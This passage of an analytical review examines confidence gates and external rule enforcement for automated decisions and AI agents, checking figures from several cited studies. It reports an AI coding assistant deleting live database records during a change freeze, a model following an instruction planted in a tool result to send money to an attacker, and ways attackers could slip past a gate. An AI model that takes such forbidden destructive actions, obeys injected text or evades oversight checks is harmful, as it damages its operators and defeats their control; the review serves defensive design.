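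The paper also reports a "64.9% risk reduction", but a fall from 5.66 to 2.72 percent is a reduction of 52 percent. The paper gives no formula for the larger figure, but its results for all four settings fit a calculation that multiplies coverage by the error rate among automated decisions and compares the product with a starting rate of about 6.1 percent. On this reading, an indefensible decision counts as removed once the gate sends it to a person, even if the person then makes the same decision. The 52 percent figure measures how much safer the automated decisions are than the average decision, while the 64.9 percent figure measures how many fewer indefensible decisions the machine makes, partly because it makes fewer decisions. Neither figure measures the reduction in indefensible decisions across Reddit, which depends on the moderators. The paper acknowledges that the gate doesn't directly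 reduce that total.

The gate's result can change with the amount of rule text the auditor sees, even when the decisions stay the same. In a test on 37,286 decisions from one large community, the auditor rated 18.2 percent as ambiguous when it saw only the titles of the rules, and 7.4 percent when it saw their full text. The gate's limit on ambiguity is 15 percent, so this community would fail with the titles alone and pass with the full text. Whoever sets such a threshold also has to specify the auditor's inputs and keep them constant.

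### When the new cases are different

A stricter threshold usually makes the permitted cases more accurate, and never makes them less accurate if the scores have no inversion zones. Doku's proof uses the fact that accuracy at the looser threshold is a weighted average of the accuracy of cases above the stricter threshold and that of cases between the two thresholds. Removing the cases in between therefore lowers accuracy only if they are more accurate than the cases that remain.

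Doku also gives a stronger condition, *rank-accuracy alignment*, which compares individual cases instead of averages. A case with a higher confidence score than another must be at least as likely to be correct. Alignment is sufficient but not necessary, because a few badly ranked cases may make no difference to the averages.

Designers can check either condition on old data, but it may not hold on new data. Doku argues that whether it holds depends on the source of the uncertainty. *Structural uncertainty* comes from having too little data about a case, such as a new patient with one visit on file. *Contextual uncertainty* comes from changes or circumstances that the data do not show, such as a new drug that a patient with twenty years of records started abroad last week. A confidence score based on the amount of data would correctly flag the first patient but rate the second as very safe.

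Doku tested whether thresholds hold on new data, using 100,000 film ratings. A model predicted how many stars a user would give a film, and its confidence depended on how many ratings the training data had for the user, the film or both. In one test the users were new, so only the number of ratings for the film could vary. In another, the model learned from early ratings and predicted later ones. The table gives the typical size of the error, in stars, as the gate held back more of the least confident predictions.

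| Predictions held back | New users | Later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.027 |
| 5% | 1.034 | 1.023 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.028 |
| 20% | 1.015 | 1.034 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 |

For new users, each stricter setting reduced the error. For later ratings, holding back a quarter of the predictions was worse than holding back none, because the gate kept predictions for users with long histories whose tastes had since changed. The differences are small, and, as Doku acknowledges, most of the evidence that gates fail under contextual uncertainty comes from this one dataset.

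Regularly resetting the threshold on recent data did little harm in Doku's test, but it didn't help either. Doku divided the later ratings into four blocks and used each block to recalibrate the gate for the next. The average error was 1.032 stars with recalibration and 1.028 without it. Almost all of that difference came from the first block, which had no earlier block to learn from. In the other three, the two methods were almost equal. Moving a threshold changes how many cases the gate permits, but not which cases have the highest confidence.

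Doku got better results by measuring uncertainty as the disagreement among five copies of the model, each trained from a different random starting point. As the share of predictions held back rose to a quarter, the error fell from 1.024 to 1.001 stars, with only one small increase. A confidence score based on how recently the user and the film had received ratings also did better than the counts.

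#### Learned exceptions

Some designers replace the confidence score with a classifier trained to recognise exceptional cases and send them to a person. Doku defined exceptions as the 5 percent of training ratings with the largest prediction errors. AUC measures the classifier's quality as the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen exception above a randomly chosen ordinary case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was about 0.71 on the training data and between 0.61 and 0.62 on new data. The share of cases with errors that large rose from 5 percent in the training data to between 14 and 16 percent in the new data.

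Doku concludes that exceptions are not a stable category, since the cases that are hard to predict today may not be hard tomorrow. That may be true, but prediction errors are normally smaller on training data than on any other data, even when nothing has changed. Doku would have needed held-out ratings from the same users and period to separate this effect from a real change. The fall was also about as large for new users and new films as for later ratings, so changing tastes are unlikely to be the main cause. A classifier that loses much of its accuracy on new data can still be better than the alternative. A similar classifier, trained to predict large errors, was a better gate for later ratings than the counts were. With a quarter of predictions held back, its error was 1.016 stars, compared with 1.035 for the counts.

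#### Damaged and unfamiliar inputs

Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, studied a gate that lets a robot act only if a model's confidence about what a person is doing reaches a threshold. On three datasets of recorded activities, the model recognised between 46 and 96.5 percent of activities correctly. They then damaged the recordings by dropping or shuffling frames or adding noise, and kept the threshold at the value that permitted 80 percent of undamaged cases.

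Gaus and colleagues tested what they call "temporal covariate shift", although the experiment did not follow a robot as its surroundings changed over months. The uncertainty score ranked errors about as well under this shift as before. On EGO4D, a set of videos filmed from the wearer's point of view, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.29 on clean recordings and 0.30 with half the frames missing. Gaus and colleagues conclude that adjusting the threshold should be enough for this kind of change, but they did not test an adjustment.

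The most striking result is a reported error rate of only 11.5 percent among the robot's actions on EGO4D with half the frames missing, although the model was wrong on about 39 percent of all cases. This is hard to believe. If the gate had still permitted 80 percent of cases, the other 20 percent would have had to contain errors equal to about 30 percent of all cases, which is impossible. The gate must have held back at least 31 percent of cases, and it could have held back that few only if every one of them was an error. On clean recordings, even the most confident tenth of cases had an error rate of 19.9 percent. Without knowing what share of cases the gate permitted on damaged recordings, we can't treat the 11.5 percent figure as good evidence that the threshold held.

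Gaus and colleagues left a fifth of the activity types out of training and tested whether the model's uncertainty was higher for those activities. The AUC was 0.35 on EGO4D, 0.42 on the second dataset and 0.49 on the third, so the uncertainty score did no better than guessing and sometimes much worse. On EGO4D, the model's average confidence was 74 percent for unfamiliar activities and 66 percent for familiar ones, probably because it classified each new activity as the most similar one from its training. A stricter threshold would make this worse, because it would tend to remove familiar activities first. When the researchers left out the rarest activities, the AUC on EGO4D rose to 0.67, so the score's performance depends on which activities are new.

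Nandakishore found a similar limit when Laya had to do an unfamiliar task on familiar subjects, deciding whether short documents from the same four kinds of work supported 120 claims. Laya was right on 61.7 percent of the claims, compared with 85.8 percent of the yes-or-no questions in its usual test. No threshold on the list permitted any claims while keeping the error rate to 10 percent. At 0.65, the gate permitted 17.5 percent of the claims and got 23.8 percent of those wrong. Nandakishore wrote the documents and claims for this test, so the results are a reason for caution but not a precise estimate.

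A gate that may receive unfamiliar inputs needs a separate check for them. For a prescription service, one simple check is a hard rule that defers any request whose drug, age group or type was absent from the calibration data. This rule catches only the kinds of novelty someone thought to list, but unlike a threshold, it doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

### Single steps and whole cases

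Many tasks take several steps, and a case runs without review only if the gate permits every step. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) measured this effect on a multinational company's purchasing records, which contain 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events. The records follow purchases from creating an order to clearing its invoice. The gate holds a step if the same situation has fewer than 50 past examples, if the orders involved are too valuable, or if the next step is too hard to predict, as measured by entropy. Two equally likely next steps give an entropy of one bit, and four give two bits.

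| Entropy limit | Single steps permitted | Whole cases permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 53.3% | 7.1% |
| 2.0 bits | 72.2% | 49.6% |

A vendor could say the second, looser gate automates 72 percent of the work, but half of the purchases would still need a person at some point. Purchases here average close to five decisions each. If holds fell at random, only about 20 percent of purchases with five decisions would pass without a hold. The real figure is higher because difficult steps tend to occur in the same purchases.

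The table also shows that a small change in the threshold can have a large effect on whole cases. Pal and Bhattacharya traced the jump to 33 situations with an entropy between 1.5 and 2.0 bits, mostly around creating an order, receiving goods and receiving an invoice. In the later part of the records, these situations account for 13.4 percent of decisions, but 69.1 percent of cases pass through at least one of them. A designer should therefore count the affected cases as well as the affected steps before moving a threshold.

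These figures don't show whether the permitted steps would be right. To test that, Pal and Bhattacharya built a simple agent from the earliest 80 percent of cases and ran it on the last 20 percent. In each situation, the agent chooses the step that most often came next in the earlier cases. With the limit at 2.0 bits, Pal and Bhattacharya predicted from the earlier cases that 67.5 percent of the permitted steps would match what the company had done, and 63.7 percent did. The prediction and the result differed by at most 4 percentage points at every limit they tried, so the estimate for single steps carried over to later cases fairly well.

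Results were much worse for whole cases. The gate permitted 42.3 percent of the later cases from start to finish, but only 16.1 percent of all later cases finished with no review and no mismatch. About 62 percent of the cases that ran without review therefore had at least one step that differed from the company's. A mismatch is not necessarily a mistake, because two steps can often happen in either order. A better agent would also match more often than one that always picks the most common step. Still, the gate's threshold was on entropy, and at two bits of entropy the best guess may be right only a quarter of the time. A threshold on predictability limits errors only if its owners have checked what error rate it corresponds to.

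Nandakishore measured the same effect by permitting a Laya case only if all five answers had a confidence of at least 0.80. Only 11 of the 200 evaluation cases passed. The answers in those cases were wrong 14.5 percent of the time, no better than with the gate on single answers.

### Differences between groups

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in one group, as in the earlier example of patients with kidney disease, and a gate can widen the difference. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) showed on five image and text datasets that letting a model abstain when unsure raised its average accuracy but could widen the gaps in accuracy between groups. For some groups, more abstention lowered accuracy.

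Suppose that 900 patients belong to group A and 100 to group B, and that the model assigns high confidence to its wrong predictions for group B.

| | No gate: errors | With gate: permitted | With gate: errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 of 900 (10%) | 700 | 14 (2%) |
| Group B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| Everyone | 110 of 1,000 (11%) | 750 | 24 (3.2%) |

The gate cuts the overall error rate by more than two thirds, but all of the improvement is in group A. The gap between the groups grows from 10 to 18 percentage points. Half of group B has to wait for a reviewer, compared with 22 percent of group A. The patients in group B who don't wait are no safer than before.

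Confident errors can arise when a model relies on a shortcut that works for most people. For example, a model might learn that patients who have taken a drug for years tolerate it well. If that is false for patients with failing kidneys, the model will be confidently wrong about them, and no confidence threshold will separate those errors from its correct answers. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the problem was worst when models relied on such shortcuts. When the researchers trained models to be similarly accurate in every group without abstention, allowing the models to abstain improved accuracy for all groups.

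Nandakishore's results allow a rough check across kinds of work. At the threshold of 0.70, 8.6 percent of permitted invoice answers and 14.7 percent of permitted security answers were wrong. The totals imply a rate of about 17 percent for customer service and agent logs together, so the highest rate behind the overall figure of 13.99 percent is about twice the lowest. Without a gate, the error rate was 19.4 percent for invoices and about 25 percent for customer service and agent logs. The gate thus cut the error rate by more than half for invoices, where the model was already best, but by only about a third for customer service and agent logs, where it was worst. The gap between them grew from about 6 to 8 percentage points, but that increase could be due to chance, partly because the ungated rates come from all 400 cases and the gated ones from only 200.

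Separate thresholds for each group can bring the error rates closer together if the scores rank cases well within every group. The group with less reliable scores then gets a stricter threshold, and more of its members wait for a reviewer. In the invented example, separate thresholds would fail if group B's errors had the highest confidence scores. The hospital would then have to improve the model for group B or send all of group B's requests to a physician. To find out whether separate thresholds would work, the hospital has to record outcomes for each group, including how many cases the gate deferred.

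## Experiments with gates on AI agents and automatic controllers

An experiment with a working gate can test whether the software follows its rule or whether the rule prevents harm. A tester can check the software by sending a request that scores above the block threshold and seeing whether the gate refuses it. A gate that blocks every score of 70 or more passes this test even if its scores are meaningless. To check whether the rule prevents harm, the tester also needs a measure of harm that doesn't come from the gate's own inputs. The recent experiments on AI agents are mostly software tests. The experiments on heating and drones come closer to measuring harm, because room temperature and vehicle position can be measured without relying on the gate's calculations.

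### Checking that the software follows its rule

Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, describes a gate for AI agents that adds up points for each request:

$$
\text{score} = \min(100,\ \text{action} + \text{resource} + \text{context} + \text{history} + \text{pattern})
$$

| Part of the score | Examples of points |
|---|---|
| Action | reading data 0, payment 35, administration 60 |
| Resource | public 0, sensitive 15, restricted 45 |
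| Context | outside the company network 20, outside working hours 15 |
| History over 24 hours | recent denial 20, unusual frequency 15 |
| Pattern | more than ten requests in a minute 20, same request repeated within five minutes 15 |

For an agent with the standard level of autonomy, the gate permits requests that score up to 39, sends those that score from 40 to 69 to a person, and blocks those that score 70 or more. A payment from a sensitive account scores 50 and goes to a person. The same payment requested at night from outside the company network scores 85, and the gate blocks it. Three denials within ten minutes start a five-minute cooldown, during which the gate blocks every request from the agent.

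These points are not probabilities, so the two cuts imply no costs that anyone could check. Fernandez calls them engineering choices.

In one test, an agent requests the same transfer 500 times, with a starting score of 35 each time. A version of the gate without memory permits all 500. The full gate permits two, sends eight to a person and blocks three, and the cooldown then blocks the other 487. The memory therefore works as specified. But the gate could respond the same way to an agent that pays 500 genuine invoices from one account in quick succession. The test doesn't specify the purpose of the transfers, so it can't show whether the gate prevented harm or delayed legitimate payments when it didn't permit the other 498.

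Software tests can still expose a badly designed rule. An earlier version of this gate counted all of an agent's requests together, so eleven harmless reads of public data raised the score of an unrelated transfer from 50 to 70, and the gate blocked the transfer instead of deferring it. Fernandez now counts requests separately for each combination of agent, action and resource, and the transfer scores 50 again in the same test.

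Separate counts have weaknesses too. When an agent repeated one sensitive transfer ten times, the gate started blocking at the fourth request. When the agent changed the account name slightly each time, the gate sent all ten requests to a person. In another test with lower limits, each agent got exactly two transfers approved before the gate intervened, so five agents working together got ten. An attacker can therefore get more transfers through by adding agents. A budget shared by the whole fleet would prevent this. Fernandez presents the steady growth as a strength, because agents gain nothing extra by cooperating.

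Calboreanu (2026), in *LATTICE*, ran a gate on 13 configurations, 10,000 times each, and got identical verdicts every time. None of 21 attempted attacks bypassed the gate, from which Calboreanu calculates a bypass rate of at most 13.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The calculation is correct for attacks drawn at random from the same source as the 21, but real attackers look for attacks the designer didn't think of. Calboreanu's guarantee against bypass also depends on complete mediation (every action must pass through the gate) and on the agent's sandbox being properly isolated.

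### Testing the choice of thresholds

Fernandez tested whether the results depend on the thresholds of 39 and 70 by applying five pairs of thresholds to the same 20 constructed requests.

| Permit at or below | Block at or above | Permitted | Deferred | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 60 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 34 | 65 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 39 | 70 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 44 | 75 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 49 | 80 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

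Fernandez reports a "false-denial rate" of zero for every pair of cuts and concludes that the results justify the default cuts. A false denial is a request that the default pair permits and another pair blocks. No request could meet this definition, because the default pair permits only scores of 39 or less and even the strictest pair blocks only scores of 60 or more.

Nobody labelled the 20 requests as harmful or harmless, so the test only measures how many scores lie between the thresholds. For example, no request scored from 40 to 44 or from 70 to 74. Labels would have helped only a little, because even if all six requests permitted by default had proved harmless, the true harm rate among permitted requests could still be as high as 39 percent at 95 percent confidence.

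Calboreanu's main test is much larger, with 4,000 sequences of proposed actions produced by models from four families (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini and Grok-4). The gate permitted no unsafe actions, but at the setting used, it permitted no actions at all without human involvement. Its coverage was zero, so its selective risk is undefined, and a gate that never permitted any action would have done equally well. Calboreanu acknowledges this and describes the result as evidence of safety, not of autonomy. The labels are also weak evidence of harm, because they came from written rules that use the same attributes as the gate.

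The comparison gate in that experiment used a confidence threshold, and its rate of wrongly allowed actions ranged from 3 percent with one model to 99.8 percent with another. A company that switches models and keeps its old threshold could therefore lose nearly all of the gate's protection. Laya's calibrator caused a similar problem because it changed the confidence scores, so a threshold of 0.70 no longer meant the same thing.

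A model can also learn when to defer. Chandrasekaran's classifier answers YES, NO or TBD, where TBD means defer. It is built on BERT, a small language model that processes text but doesn't hold conversations. It accepts at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, which is too short for the history of a typical agent session. On the 44,597 test cases, it was worst at recognising those it should defer, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.80 for TBD, compared with 0.83 for YES and 0.85 for NO. The test measures only agreement with labels, because none of the answers led to an action. Chandrasekaran expects a wrong action to do more harm than a needless deferral in many settings, but leaves users to estimate the harm of each.

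### Rules in the prompt and rules outside the model

The simplest way to restrict an AI agent is to write the rule into its instructions. In July 2025, according to an incident report that Calboreanu cites, an AI coding assistant deleted 1,206 records from a company's live database during a freeze on changes. If the database had blocked all changes during the freeze, the assistant could not have deleted the records, whether or not it followed its instructions.

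Fernandez tested the outside approach on a small language model, DeepSeek-R1 8B, in a session of five tool calls. The result of a weather lookup contained a planted instruction to transfer money to an attacker. The model attempted the transfer twice, and the gate blocked both attempts because any transfer from a restricted account scores 80. The score does not depend on the amount or the recipient, so the gate also blocked a legitimate transfer of 50 dollars, and this third denial started the cooldown.

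Unlike the 500 identical transfers, this demonstration involves a definite harm, but it is a single scripted session, and the gate would have blocked every such transfer anyway. The effects can also outlast the cooldown. In a longer test, a system audit scored 60 before an attack, and the gate referred it to a person. An hour after the attack, the audit scored 75 and the gate blocked it, because three denials add 15 points to the scores of an agent's requests for 24 hours. An attacker who can't steal money through the agent may still be able to stop some of its ordinary work.

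#### A direct comparison on bank cases

*Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, had to approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline invented bank cases. In one arrangement, the bank's policy appeared only in the prompt. In the other, software outside the model also enforced eight fixed rules. For example, it declined cases with a risk above 0.9 and a sanctions flag, escalated those over a million dollars with a risk above 0.7, and deferred those with less than 15 percent of the information. The software also checked the model's explanations, prepared the list of options and fixed the random seed in advance.

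The two arrangements each decided 300 cases under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,400 decisions. A deferral counts as empty if its explanation lacks either details of the case or a reason why they prevent a decision.

| Condition | Accuracy, prompt only | Accuracy, with outside rules | Empty deferrals, prompt only | Empty deferrals, with outside rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 42.2% | 90.9% | 27.3% | 7.4% |
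| Risk scores shifted, mostly upwards | 42.1% | 86.8% | 50.0% | 13.5% |
| Information removed | 33.1% | 38.8% | 45.3% | 8.8% |
| Cases moved close to thresholds | 33.9% | 63.6% | 46.5% | 25.6% |

Under normal conditions, the correlation between decisions and correct answers rose from 0.43 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The effect is large, but the experiment favours the outside rules because another set of fixed rules generated the correct answers, partly from the same risk score that the gate uses. High accuracy therefore means that the two sets of rules agreed. No customer or bank could be harmed in either arrangement.

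The outside rules can also account for only part of the improvement. They decided 32.7 percent of the normal cases, so they could have added at most 32.7 points to the accuracy, and only if the model had previously got all of those cases wrong. Accuracy rose by 48.7 points, so at least 16 points must have come from better decisions by the model on the other cases, perhaps because the software now prepared its options.

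The result for empty deferrals is weaker still. When a rule defers a case, the software fills in a template that names the threshold and the missing information, and the scoring method gives that template full marks by design. About 41 percent of the deferrals the model still wrote itself were empty, compared with 27 percent in the prompt-only arrangement. The prompt-only figure probably comes from about 11 deferrals, 3 of them empty. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González acknowledge that the difference in empty deferrals is statistically significant only when information is missing, although a broader measure of how informative the deferrals are improved significantly in every condition.

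The paper's main conclusion is that a bank should measure how informative its deferrals are separately from how accurate its decisions are. This is based on the cases with missing information, where the outside rules produced their most informative deferrals and their least accurate decisions. The templates guarantee part of that result, but the advice is still good, because a clear explanation of why a case needs review isn't evidence that the other decisions were right.

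Another test measured how easily wording changes a decision. Reversing the order of the fields and softening the language about risk changed 33.3 percent of decisions in the prompt-only arrangement and 26.0 percent with the outside rules. Wording does not affect a rule based on numbers and flags. If none of the cases decided by rule changed, about 39 percent of the rest did, which would mean the outside rules had not made the model itself more consistent.

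The researchers also switched off the outside mechanisms one at a time and concluded that each is necessary, but the results don't support this for all of them. They expected the model to become more sensitive to wording when it prepared its own options again, but the share of changed decisions fell slightly, from 26.0 to 23.7 percent. The check on explanations has better support, since empty deferrals rose from 7.4 to 10.9 percent without it, though both rates are low and the difference is again small.

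#### Fixed rules and models as judges

The case for enforcing a rule outside the model is strongest when software can directly read the facts the rule depends on, such as an amount or a sanctions flag. AgentSpec, a language for writing such rules, prevented over 90 percent of unsafe executions in tests with coding agents, according to Calboreanu's review of earlier work.

Another design in the same review uses language models to judge what an agent intends. It intercepted between 93.0 and 98.5 percent of the threats in a test set of 1,081 samples, but a typical check took about a second, compared with about six millionths of a second for Calboreanu's fixed rules. A model that reads the agent's text may detect a suspicious purpose that isn't recorded in any field, but its verdict can vary and an attacker can try to manipulate it. A designer could run the fixed rules first and use the model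 only to make the outcome stricter, so that manipulating the model could never overturn a block.

### When the danger never reaches the gate

A gate outside the model still depends on information from other software. Fernandez started with 20 requests, and the gate deferred or blocked 14 of them. Fernandez then simulated a filter that removed the risk information before the requests reached the gate. The gate permitted all 20, following its rule each time, and someone reading the log would have seen no denials.

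Fernandez's remedy is to monitor the share of requests that the gate defers or blocks. When the simulated filter stripped a quarter of the requests, this share fell from 70 to 57 percent and the monitor raised an alarm, three batches before the share reached zero. The check takes little effort and is worth having, but the share also falls when agents make safer requests, so a person has to investigate each alarm.

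Fernandez also sends dangerous requests to the gate to check that it can still refuse them, and the gate blocked all 60. This confirms that the rule works, but the test would not detect the filter because the requests went straight to the gate. To detect it, the test requests would need to enter where real ones do.

In another experiment, an attacker who knows the scoring formula sends only requests that score zero, and the gate permits them all. Fernandez treats this as a serious form of evasion, but the requests only read public data under normal circumstances. If their labels are true, the formula has limited the attacker to reading public data, as intended. The danger is that a label may be false, such as when a confidential file is marked as public.

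### Measuring harm in a simulated building

Saydirasulovich, Davronbekov and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Measurement Study of Runtime Governance*, measured how a gate affects the temperature of a simulated room. An AI model trained on real occupancy data proposes temperature settings. Before a setting takes effect, the gate's checks include whether it is between 15 and 30 °C and whether the data behind it have a valid time and source. Separate software then scores how far and for how long the room's temperature is outside a safe range, in degree-minutes. The gate never receives this score, so the experiment tests whether the rule prevents harm in the simulation.

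The researchers then changed the conditions so that they differed from the model's training data.

| Arrangement | Unsafe exposure (degree-minutes) |
|---|---|
| No gate | 1,185.3 |
| Gate with the basic checks | 954.8 |
| Perfectly accurate gate that keeps the previous setting after a refusal | 924.8 |
| Less accurate gate that switches to a safe setting after a refusal | 727.7 |
| Check with perfect information | 1.2 |

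The basic checks reduced unsafe exposure by 19.4 percent. They couldn't do much more because a setting can be within the permitted range and still be wrong for the room. For example, 16 °C may be fine for an empty office but too cold for an occupied one. Most of the remaining avoidable exposure came from the gate's poor estimate of whether anyone was there, so better information about the room would help more than a narrower range.

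A gate also has to be compared with using no AI. Under the changed conditions, a thermostat with one fixed rule produced 50 percent more unsafe exposure than the AI controller, but the AI controller needed 38 percent more heating by the study's measure. Saydirasulovich and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between safety and energy, and do not claim it proves that a building needs AI control.

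#### When undoing an action helps

Reversing bad actions helped little in the simulated room, though some designers prefer it to restricting actions in advance. Restoring the last accepted setting after a bad command removed only a further 0.2 percent of the unsafe exposure. The room typically takes 61 minutes to recover, even though the gate decides in 0.44 milliseconds.

To find out when reversal is worthwhile, the researchers varied how fast the simulated system responds. Their *operating-envelope criterion* requires that the system return to a safe state before the next command arrives, and that the monitor check the system often enough to catch a problem before the system leaves the safe range. Reversal removed about 95 percent of the unsafe exposure in systems that could recover faster than commands arrived, and at most 14.7 percent in those that couldn't.

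Saydirasulovich and colleagues claim this only for the kind of heating system they simulated, but designers can ask the same questions about other actions before they rely on reversal. For example, an agent may be able to restore a file it deleted from a backup within seconds, but it can't take back a confidential email that somebody has already read.

### Holding an action while the world moves

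In the building experiment, the gate with perfect accuracy did worse than a less accurate one because it kept the previous setting whenever it refused a new one. The previous setting might have suited the room an hour earlier but no longer suit it. Deferring an action creates the same problem, because whatever was already happening continues in the meantime.

*Confidence-Gated Vision-Only Heading Alignment for UAV–UGV Cooperative Systems* (Ahmari, Hemmati and colleagues, 2026) tests a gate on recordings of a drone and a ground vehicle in a laboratory. A model estimates the heading from the vehicle's position and size in the camera image. The gate sends a new heading to the drone only if the vehicle fills at least 2.56 percent of the image and recent estimates vary by no more than about 0.26 degrees. Otherwise it holds, and it has no block outcome. The researchers chose the thresholds on one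 part of the recordings and tested them on another.

The experiment compared two fallbacks for when the gate holds. One repeats the last command, and the other, a "bounded blend", moves the command part of the way towards the new estimate. The table gives the average command error in degrees.

| Condition | Estimates accepted by the gate | No gate | Gate, repeats last command | Gate, blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
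| Clean recordings | 96.4% | 0.094 | 0.102 | 0.100 |
| Most noise in the vehicle's size | 54.0% | 0.228 | 0.350 | 0.248 |
| Most noise in the vehicle's position | 1.6% | 0.748 | 3.215 | 0.496 |

At the highest level of position noise, the estimates the gate accepted had an average error of 0.44 degrees, compared with 0.75 for all estimates. But it accepted so few that the drone would have followed an old command nearly all the time, and the average error of the commands rose to more than four times what it was without a gate. The error rate of permitted actions alone would not have revealed this problem. The commands were also very smooth, which an operator could mistake for good control.

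Blending cut the error to 0.50 degrees, but the gate held more than 98 percent of the time in that condition, so nearly all the commands came from the fallback, which averages out noise. Ahmari and colleagues didn't test blending without a gate, which might have worked just as well. In the other two conditions, having no gate worked best. The drone in the recordings couldn't respond to the new commands, so the experiment measures errors in commands, not whether a drone would have missed its target or crashed.

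The two experiments need different fallbacks. When the gate refuses a setting, the building controller can return to a temperature that is reasonably safe for anyone in the room. A drone has no heading that is safe everywhere, so it needs some recent information, even if that information is poor. Designers therefore have to choose the fallback for each kind of action and test it together with the gate, because changing the fallback can alter the results more than changing the threshold.

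#### A fallback for the prescription gate

The same applies to slower decisions. In case B, where a patient on a blood thinner has new bruises, permitting the full 90-day renewal has an expected cost of 6 and a review costs 1. If each day of waiting without tablets adds another 1, deferring costs more than permitting once the wait exceeds five days, so the gate was right to defer only if the physician answers by then.

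A fallback can reduce the expected loss from waiting. For example, the pharmacy could supply seven days of tablets during the review. If the risk is spread evenly over the 90 days, the expected loss from harm caused by those tablets is about 0.47. Including the review, the expected loss from deferral is then about 1.5, as long as the physician answers within the week.

The assumption that the risk is spread evenly over time could be badly wrong for this patient, since new bruises may mean that the danger is greatest now. The hospital would have to decide for each drug whether a few more days of treatment are safer than a gap. Giving the pregnant patient in case C even a few days' supply of lisinopril would defeat the hard rule, so the fallback must also pass the gate's hard rules.

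## What happens to deferred cases

The prescription gate's thresholds of 0.01 and 0.90 are based on the assumption that the physician who reviews a deferred renewal always decides correctly. Reviewers make mistakes, and the best thresholds depend on how often they do.

### Thresholds for a fallible reviewer

Suppose that reviewers pass half of the harmful renewals they see and never refuse a harmless one. The costs are still 1 for a review, 100 for a harmful renewal and 10 for a needless refusal. If $p$ is the probability of harm, deferring a renewal costs 1 for the review plus 100 with probability $p/2$, for an expected cost of $1 + 50p$.

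The gate should permit when permitting costs no more than that:

$$
100p \le 1 + 50p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \le \frac{1}{50} = 0.02
$$

It should block when blocking costs no more than that:

$$
10(1-p) \le 1 + 50p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge \frac{9}{60} = 0.15
$$

The block threshold moves most, as it does with an imperfect medical test. At a risk of 0.5, the expected loss is 1 for a perfect review, 5 for a refusal, and 26 for a review by these physicians. Case B, the patient on a blood thinner with new bruises, has a risk of 0.06 and still goes to a physician, but the expected loss from deferring it rises from 1 to 4.

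| Harmful cases that reviewers catch | Permit at or below | Block at or above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 25% | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 11% | 0.091 | 0.091 |

Reviewers who catch 11 percent of harmful cases or fewer are not worth their cost, and the gate should permit or block every case without deferring any. A hospital with careless reviewers should permit more renewals automatically, because the calculation takes the reviewers as given. Expected losses still rise with every step down the table, so improving the reviewers would be better than loosening the thresholds.

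A hospital can estimate how often its reviewers catch harmful renewals by mixing invented ones with real ones, as long as the pharmacy never dispenses the invented ones. The estimate is rough unless the sample is large. If physicians catch 25 of 50 planted cases, the true share could be from about 36 to 64 percent, which puts the block threshold between 0.12 and 0.20.

### Reviewers who follow the machine

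*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation. But its advice was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten.

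The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. All the advice in the last block was wrong, so they rejected 58 percent of it, close to the one half assumed in the cost example. Only six of the 48 physicians reported afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, rising to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes.

Half of the physicians had to record their own diagnosis before they saw the advice. This step, which many designers recommend, didn't help. These physicians' first diagnoses stayed about as accurate throughout, but in the last block their final diagnoses were 52 percent accurate, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the advice first. Schlicker and colleagues found that physicians lost confidence in their own diagnoses faster than they lost trust in the AI, so some may have doubted themselves instead of the AI. More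 than a third of the participants were final-year medical students. In the last block, the researchers also deliberately paired each sound with the wrong image, so the AI's advice was not the only change.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the effect was larger. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. An AI that is wrong in 30 percent of cases would be a poor product, so the experiment measures how people respond to bad advice, not how often they would receive it.

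In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect among 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts worked first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7 percent of cases they abandoned a correct estimate because of wrong advice. Half of the images had a time limit. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the errors larger, because the experts moved closer to the AI's figure when they had less time.

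*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all gave experts tasks that fitted their work, and three other studies of experts on realistic tasks found only weak evidence of it. According to the survey, much of the bias may come from participants who have no reason to check the advice.

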